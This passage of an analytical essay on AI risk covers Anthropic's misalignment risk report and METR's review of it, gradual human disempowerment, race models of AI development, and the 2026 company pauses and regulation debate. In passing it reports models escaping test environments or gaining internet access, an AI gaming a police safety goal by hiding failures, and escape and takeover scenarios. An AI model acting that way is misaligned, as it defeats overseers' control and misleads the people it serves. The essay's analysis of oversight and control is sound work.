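Anthropic has tried to show that its own models are safe in this respect. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that undiscovered severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably reduce the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic rated the risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) points out that Anthropic had rated it "very low" in its previous report.

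Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

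The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. METR had also reviewed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the spring, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from that model as very low but not negligible.

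The reason the risk is low matters as much as the rating. If the models were safe because Anthropic knew how to align them, more capable successors might be safe too, but if they are safe because they could not do much damage even if they tried, each improvement removes some of the protection. In terms of Carlsmith's steps, people have not yet shown that alignment is easy or that they would correct every fault in time, and they have mostly not had to, because the systems were not capable enough. Someone will have to repeat the assessment for every stronger model, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

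## What a machine-dominated society would be, and how it could arise gradually

A society could give machines control one job at a time, without a breakout or a machine that seeks power. METR's reviews of Anthropic looked for AI systems that might act against people. Reviews like these would miss such a handover, because every system involved could be doing what its users wanted. The handover would also be hard to notice, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as machine dominance.

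### Who decides, and whether people could change it

Four questions distinguish machine dominance from ordinary automation. Who does the work? Who holds the resources, such as money, land and computing power? Who makes the decisions that set society's direction? And could people, acting together, change the arrangement?

A society is machine-dominated when machines make most of the decisions that set its course and people can no longer take those decisions back. Knowing who does the work or controls the resources is not enough to identify such a society. Machines already do most of the digging and nearly all of the arithmetic in rich countries without being in charge. Legal ownership can hide machine control, since a company that AI ran entirely could still have human shareholders with no idea what it was doing. Work and resources matter mainly because they give people the means to take decisions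 back from machines.

If a minister signs off on all of an AI's recommendations because nobody in the ministry can check them, the AI is making the decisions.

People must also be able to take decisions back in practice. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs caused a trillion-dollar fall in the stock market in about 36 minutes. Exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades afterwards. Whittlestone and Clarke point out that in a war, no authority above the two sides could step in.

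Some cases are harder to classify:

| Society | Who does the work | Who holds the resources | Who decides | Could people reverse it? | Machine-dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are everywhere, but people can switch them off | Machines | People | People | Yes | No |
| People are rich but cannot switch the machines off | Machines | People, at least on paper | Unclear | Only if they can still redirect the machines | Depends on the previous answer |
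| A few people rule through obedient AI | Machines | The rulers | The rulers | The rulers could, but nobody else | No |
| Voters give AI power that they can take back | Machines | People | Machines, within limits | Yes | No |
| Voters give AI power for good | Machines | Machines | Machines | No | Yes |

An off switch is worth little if nobody has tried it. A country that lets machines run its hospitals and tax offices could shut each system down for a week every year while people do the work by hand. This would be expensive and annoying, but it would show that people were still in charge. Without these tests, the country might find out in an emergency that it could no longer manage a week without the machines.

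The most difficult case is a rich society that cannot switch off its machines. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes an "ecosystem" of interdependent AI agents in which no single agent can dominate. People could not shut it down because they would rely on it as heavily as they rely on the internet and the power grid. A society could depend completely on its machines and still be in charge, provided it could redirect them. No country could give up its power grid, for example, but people decide who gets connected and what they pay. Redirecting the machines would be difficult in Takahashi's ecosystem if the agents' combined behaviour became too complex to predict. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar fear that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will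 understand finance, politics or science any more.

A society that a few people rule through AI is a human tyranny rather than a machine-dominated society, though most of the population might not care about the difference. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and tax collectors, any of whom might refuse an order, and obedient machines would remove this weakness. Such a tyranny could later become machine-dominated if the rulers came to rely on AI advice they could not check.

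Handing power to AI can amount to machine dominance even if everyone votes for it. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates because they expect better decisions, and they can take the power back by passing a law. Giving AI control of the budget on the same terms would be delegation, but giving it up for good would be machine dominance, and later generations would have had no say. Whether machine dominance has happened is a separate question from whether it would be bad, and some people might welcome it. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

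### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Whittlestone and Clarke thought a slow takeover might be more plausible than a sudden one, with people not quite realising that they were losing control until society depended almost entirely on AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned this idea into a detailed argument with six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
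2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If machines replace people, both kinds of influence get weaker.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will achieve those results more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
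6. If they all drift away from human interests, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Whittlestone and Clarke give an example of AI efficiently achieving the wrong result. A police force uses AI to make a city safer, and later discovers that the system has made people report feeling safer by driving down complaints and hiding information about failures. If the police can no longer work without the system by then, it may be very hard to correct.

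Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives to adopt AI, of which competition is the most familiar. If one insurer lets AI settle claims in seconds, a rival that pays people to check each claim will have higher costs and slower service. Machines are also easier to multiply, since training a surgeon takes a decade or more and copying a trained model takes very little time. Employers must also follow rules on hours, safety and dismissal for human workers that do not apply to software. Finally, people may stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace those skills. If students think AI will do all the accounting, fewer of them will study it and firms will cut their training. A few years later, the shortage of good accountants will be another reason to use AI.

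Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist these pressures to lose out eventually to those who give in. This is too strong for much of the economy, because governments can protect human jobs by law if they want to. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, and attendants were still filling tanks there more than 75 years later because the ban kept cheaper competitors out. Such protection is harder when countries compete, since no law can stop a rival from automating its army.

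Kulveit and colleagues think the links between economy, culture and state would make it hard to use one part of society to correct another, for instance by taxing automated companies and sharing out the money. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws then raise their profits further. A state funded by taxes on AI companies rather than on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI also gives the state new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organise.

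These links can also work against the powerful. American railway and oil companies bought a great deal of political influence in the late nineteenth century, and public anger about it helped produce the antitrust laws. The argument is incomplete without some reason to expect AI companies to escape a similar reaction.

The loss of influence could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, and even get richer, while their share of power shrinks. Suppose people receive all the income in an economy today. If their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 2 percent. They could still be in charge if they kept control of the law and the army, but it would be surprising if they stayed in charge for long with so little of the income.

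In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basics such as food, land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to "cattle in an industrial farm", a much grimmer picture than Butler's well-kept horses and dogs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment if machine-run businesses outbid people for land and electricity.

### Do institutions serve people because they need their work?

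Most of this argument depends on the claim that economies and states treat people well because they need them. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 because tractors took over their work. That decline supports the claim, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to people, because horses could not vote, own farms or protest.

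Oil states are a closer comparison. A government that can sell oil needs little tax from its citizens, and many such governments are undemocratic, though scholars dispute how much of this is due to the oil. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If AI profits affect governments as oil revenue does, countries with strong institutions may cope much better than the rest.

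Pensioners are a problem for the claim, because they do little paid work and rich democracies still spend heavily on them. They have votes, savings, and children who care about them, and none of these depends on an employer currently needing their work.

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment either, because labour gives people power only if they can withhold it. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and treated them appallingly. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century. Wages in England rose despite laws to hold them down, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied their peasants more tightly to the land.

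The claim is therefore too simple, but a weaker version is hard to dismiss. People get their influence from several sources, including work, votes, property and the ability to cause trouble, and these sources support each other. Pensioners can rely on their votes and savings because officials, judges and police officers carry out the law and could all refuse to work for a government that ignored it. No society has made its workers, officials and soldiers unnecessary at the same time, so there is no historical evidence on whether votes and property would survive such a change.

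Property is probably the best substitute for work. If everybody owned shares in the companies that ran the machines, people could live as comfortable retirees do now. This would protect them as long as courts enforced their rights and they could tell whether the companies were being honest.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Employment figures should be among the first places to look for signs that machines are replacing people. A November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the totals as about 31.9 million jobs, against 33.4 million if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment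 had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had cut white-collar jobs mostly by not hiring, rather than by laying people off.

These figures do not establish that AI is the cause. A gap between employment and its old trend shows only that something changed, and the researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The timing also weakens the case for AI, because April 2023 was about five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies could have replaced many people with it.

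In the study's data on job advertisements, the share for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But those industries may also have hired unusually many beginners in 2021 and 2022, which would raise the average and make the drop look larger.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) came closer to testing the cause. It used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a loss of customers or more expensive credit. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces human work rather than assisting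 it, and persisted when the study excluded technology firms.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper for the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment in the occupations that use AI most. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude, and found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023. Both results could be right, because an occupation can hire fewer beginners without its total employment changing much. Together they make it likely that AI has begun to affect some workers, but they do not explain the 1.5 million.

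Even if AI accounted for every missing job, the total would be only about 1 percent of American employment. The figures also measure who does the work, which is the weakest of the four signs of machine dominance. Data on how often officials and managers overrule AI recommendations would be more informative. But the drop in hiring of beginners could matter more than its size suggests, because today's juniors would be the ones with enough experience to check the machines in 2040.

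### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one harm reinforces the next and meets almost no resistance. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. People have organised against disruptive machines before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

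The workers AI threatens may be better at resisting, since many are skilled professionals who know how to organise. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a later conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. The outcome could differ from place to place, since strong worker protection in the European Union might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrict what companies do.

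People may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. With AI, however, the expectation could prevent the outcome people expect. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's responses to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. There are already small examples of such responses. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Many of them were probably thinking of their electricity bills rather than machine rule, but their opposition could still limit the computing capacity available for AI.

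Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They expect states to use AI for security as well, which would make a revolution much harder. Past revolts support this. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the looms spread anyway. Successful revolutions have often needed soldiers to change sides, which automated weapons presumably would not do. In Petrograd in 1917, for example, troops stopped firing on the crowds and joined them.

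Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed transition to machine dominance is unlikely. But unrest prevents machine dominance only if it succeeds, and Jedlička accepts that a revolt could fail and leave the existing order stronger. Some societies might therefore still end up disempowered. Unrest probably has the best chance of success early on, while companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers, but that is also when people have the least to complain about.

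### Russell's two transitions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes two transitions, which helps in thinking about this problem of timing. Gardels quotes him in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, from an interview given in the month of the Hugging Face break-in. One transition is the loss of control itself, after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". The other comes earlier, when AI is on course to reach the level at which control is lost before people could solve the control problem, which is how to keep very capable systems safe.

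Suppose that solving the control problem takes ten years of serious work, and that people will lose control in 2040 if nobody solves it, so the last safe year to start is 2030. If work hasn't started by 2031, only nine years remain for a ten-year job, even though nothing looks wrong and people still run everything. Russell calls this earlier transition "much more difficult to perceive". It is hard to perceive because nobody knows how long the work will take or when people would lose control.

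"Most of the people I talk to say we have already passed that point," Russell added. This is weak evidence, because the people who talk to Russell about losing control of AI are not a random sample. Gardels goes further than the quote and says the transition to loss of control is itself under way. The agents at Hugging Face did not prove that, since people stopped them.

Passing the earlier point does not make the later one inevitable. Slower AI development would leave more time, and AI might help researchers solve the control problem faster. In the example, a two-year delay agreed in 2031 would put people back on the safe side.

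The reasoning also applies to gradual disempowerment, where the slow step is rebuilding human skill. If a country needs fifteen years to train a new generation of surgeons, it must start well before the last experienced ones retire. Once too few remain to teach, the country will depend on its surgical machines for many years, even if something goes wrong with them.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

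In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give AI such power. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should.

The case for handing control to AI starts from self-driving cars. If statistics show they crash less than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. If AI also became better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, insisting on human control would cause avoidable deaths, and might be unethical as well as irrational. Mills listed remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that were consistent with this argument. Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI,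 and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Other executives objected to the whole idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In an earlier lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accepted this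 because they thought it was inevitable rather than good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a published version of the lecture, presents the argument as his own view rather than OpenAI's. Elon Musk sounded more resigned and repeated his old prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors", which is close to what Butler expected in 1863.

Amodei replied on the day the article came out, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He argued that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that people should not give up self-government for safety or efficiency. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society, which he opposes, with AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that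 Amodei thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including its use to build more powerful AI without enough supervision. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Axios stood by its report, and a spokesperson told Newsweek that it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. He did attack his rivals for, in his view, repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

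The Axios report and Amodei's denial contradict each other less than the headlines did. Axios reported support for handing over some decisions, and Amodei denied wanting to hand over government. Most of the remarks Mills listed fit that distinction. The economy in which AI distributes resources does not fit it well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, Amodei had described that economy as one possibility and had not recommended it.

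The distinction is clear for a car but not for a welfare office. A system that decides one claim for benefits from beginning to end completes a task. If it decides every claim for ten years, and the officials who used to do so have left, it has in effect taken over much of the country's welfare policy. The comparison with cars is also weak because people agree on what a crash is, so they can check whether the machine drives better, but they have no agreed way to check whether it has written a better budget.

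*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though it also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Such limits could help against a sudden takeover but would do less against gradual disempowerment. That doesn't require superintelligence, only machines that do each job a little better or more cheaply than the person who has it now.

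## Why development continues: each advance is useful to those who control it

It may look inconsistent for OpenAI's leaders to want limits on AI and still keep improving it, but there is an old argument that people would go on improving AI even if they all feared the result, because each improvement is so useful:

1. Each advance in AI benefits whoever controls it.
2. The benefit comes at once and goes mostly to the developer and its customers, while the risk comes later and falls on everybody.
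3. Whoever holds back loses ground to those who carry on.
4. Development therefore continues, even past the point at which people can no longer control the systems.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $10 billion by releasing a new model, but the release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and releasing the model looks profitable. If it holds the model back, a rival with a similar one may take the profit and impose the same risk on everyone.

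### Vinge and Warwick

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge claimed in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that if people can create greater-than-human intelligence, they will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. He wrote that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are so compelling that forbidding advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

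Vinge also expected competition to work against safety measures. He disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One week for the jailers would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge also had little faith in built-in rules, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and people would choose the more capable machine.

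A ban would also have to cover a lot of work that looks harmless. Vinge thought that better computer networks, and better ways for people to work with computers, could lead to superhuman intelligence too, mostly without their developers recognising it. Each step would be worth taking on its own merits, so there might be no obvious place to stop.

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, made a similar case in *March of the Machines* (1997). He thought economic incentives would drive automation, and that arms races would push armies to give their machines more and more autonomy. The war in Ukraine gives some support to his military argument. Both sides have fitted drones with software that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A drone that always waited for a human decision would be easier to control but less useful in that war.

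The historian of science John Durant replied in a review that computers are expressions of human power, and that people use the machines rather than the other way around. He also asked why Warwick kept working on cybernetics if he believed his own thesis. One possible answer, based on the third premise, is that one professor's resignation would not have stopped anyone else.

### A race between two teams

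*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competition mathematically. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, its AI has a 40 percent chance of working as intended and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

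A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival succeeds, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by d = 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.8. This would give the follower a payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to drop precautions until overtaking it is no longer worth the extra risk. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can win with a level just below s − d, or lose and expect s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when

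s − d = s(1 − e), which gives s = d/e

The leader's safety level is therefore 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. A leader ahead by 0.5 or more could take full precautions and still win, while one with no lead would take none.

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all possible leads. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.

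| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Here extra competitors make the race more dangerous whatever the teams know. The race is safest when the teams know nothing. This weakens the case for developers publishing more about their models, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement requires.

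In the model, only the first AI matters, capabilities are fixed, every precaution slows a team down, teams know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, and there is no government. Its percentages therefore do not estimate the real chance of disaster. But the teams share fully in any disaster and take that into account, so the race is dangerous even without the second premise. Ignorance of the risk or indifference to it would presumably make the race more dangerous.

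Both teams in the example would gain from a binding agreement to take every precaution. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could get almost 0.8 by breaking the agreement.

### Russell's dilemma

Stuart Russell thinks the heads of AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In this dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Gardels quotes Russell as saying that if a company head refused to release another system until somebody had solved the control problem, the investors would fire this person, "and no good would come of it." According to Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

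A company that really would stop if all the others did faces an easier problem than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a prisoner betrays even a partner who is certain to stay silent. The company only needs to be sure that the others will stop, and inspections might be enough for that. In the race model, this is true of the leader, which has no reason to cut precautions unless the follower does, but not of the follower. A promise to slow down is therefore easier to believe from the leading company than from the one just behind it, but an agreement needs both.

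Russell thinks such statements signal that governments should step in. One company head told him that governments would not do so before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded a disaster of that size as the best case. He feared that they would otherwise not intervene until something much bigger, and perhaps irreversible, went wrong.

### Money and rivalry with China

The sums involved make the first premise easy to believe. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that the world's annual economic output is about $100 trillion, and that a company whose AI could replace human workers might capture a large part of it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to go public. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam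 Altman discussed a voluntary pause with his staff in September, at a time when so many people were using OpenAI's new Astra model that the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 broke records. The shares dipped below the $83 offer price in the week before November 30 but stood at $98.85 that morning, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributed the difference partly to investor pressure. That pressure is plausible, but the share price isn't evidence of it, since the shares were up about 8 percent that morning. Investors may not have minded a short wait, or they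 may have been reacting to something else.

Rivalry with China supports the third premise, though it does not justify developing AI as fast as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as limits on chip exports, and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees about the lead in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. For example, a country that is two years ahead would still be 21 months ahead after a three-month delay.

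A leader can also lose its lead suddenly through theft. In the interview with Patel, Paul Christiano warned that China could steal a frontier model, or the methods for building it, in the middle of an intelligence explosion. American companies might then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. In the race model, theft would cut the lead to zero, and the leader would then take no precautions. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their secrets.

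### The pauses of 2026

Several companies did hold back in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the stricter safeguards the company now uses.

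Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

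These decisions refute the claim that no company will ever slow down. They do much less to weaken the argument that development continues, because it did continue. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within four weeks of announcing its August pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The pauses are also consistent with the race model, in which a leader uses part of its lead to take precautions and a follower stops chasing when the risk gets too high. A company that gives up six weeks when it is a few months ahead fits that pattern quite well. A company that stopped for a year while its rivals passed it would be much stronger evidence against the third premise, but no company has done that.

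OpenAI's pauses are more of a problem for the second premise. The company stopped because its own models had escaped, so the harm was immediate and affected OpenAI itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company that expects such trouble within a year has a selfish reason to be careful, even if others would suffer most of the harm.

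### Pacing proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

If anyone who slows down alone falls behind, the obvious remedy is a rule for everyone. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei took up the phrase in September. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. But he argued that one or two extra years of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

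He proposed placing outside evaluators at every frontier developer, setting common limits for companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Endorsement was easy, however, because it committed nobody to a date or limit.

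Amodei's essay of November 30 was more specific, outlining a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a waiting period before a new model could help build the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that he also wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", in which the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large developers with one family of models can easily pay for audits, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. In September he had told the companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin,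 2026) reports that Sacks accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel" and thought product liability should discipline them. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic."

The suspicion about motives is reasonable. Karpf, who does want regulation, also points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. But this is weak evidence about the company's motive, because in the race model a leader would make the same proposal whether it feared disaster or wanted to protect its position. In the example, the leader gains 0.6 from a binding agreement and the follower only 0.3.

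A more useful question is whom each rule would hurt. Audits are hardest on small companies unless the law exempts them. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A waiting period should most hurt the company whose models help most with research, which is probably the leader. It would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals.

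Sacks's alternative is liability, but no court could make a trillion-dollar company pay for $100 trillion of damage. Liability can deter a company from releasing a model that deletes its customers' files, though it gets weaker as the possible harm grows beyond what the company could pay. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability would not be enough on its own. The pauses show that companies can restrain themselves to some extent without a new law. Sacks has not explained how a careful company would stay in business if the pauses had to last years instead of weeks.

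The dispute was unresolved at the start of December 2026. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Congress had passed nothing. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described political inaction in Washington within days of the first essay. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that the second was received coolly outside Anthropic.

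### Technologies that people have held back

Vinge's claim that a ban merely hands the technology to someone else is too strong, because people have given up many useful technologies. *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists nuclear power, human cloning, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. Grace notes that American regulators kept vaccines against group A streptococcus out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterium killed about half a million people a year.

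Editing the genes of human embryos is one of her best cases. It might make a country's citizens healthier, yet hardly any country has pursued it, even though no treaty forced them all to abstain. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had produced edited twins, China imprisoned him instead of expanding his programme. Unlike AI, however, embryo editing causes scandal at once and would take decades to give a country any advantage, which is the reverse of the second premise.

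Nuclear power is a weaker comparison because a country that stopped building reactors could burn coal or gas instead. A software company that stopped using AI might have no substitute if its competitors kept using it.

Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in their military value. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Inspections, alliances and pressure from the great powers persuaded many countries that could have built them not to. But these measures worked mainly on countries that had no bomb. Only South Africa has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up, while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands. Frontier AI developers are more like the superpowers than the countries that held back, so the small number of nuclear-armed countries is less reassuring about AI than it may seem.

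The current pacing proposals most resemble the 1970s pause in research on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. Scientists drew up safety rules the following year at a conference at Asilomar in California, the work resumed, and a large industry grew out of it. The pause was short and let scientists keep most of the benefit. It also involved a fairly small community of researchers, few of whom had investors to satisfy, and the dangers turned out to be smaller than many had feared.

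Restraint would be easier with AI because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could track and cap the computing power that goes into it. He would forbid only systems that combine high autonomy, broad abilities and superhuman intelligence, and keep powerful tools that have at most two of these. Restraint would then mean giving up far fewer of AI's benefits, since a tool that helps to find cancer drugs does not also need to be able to run a company.

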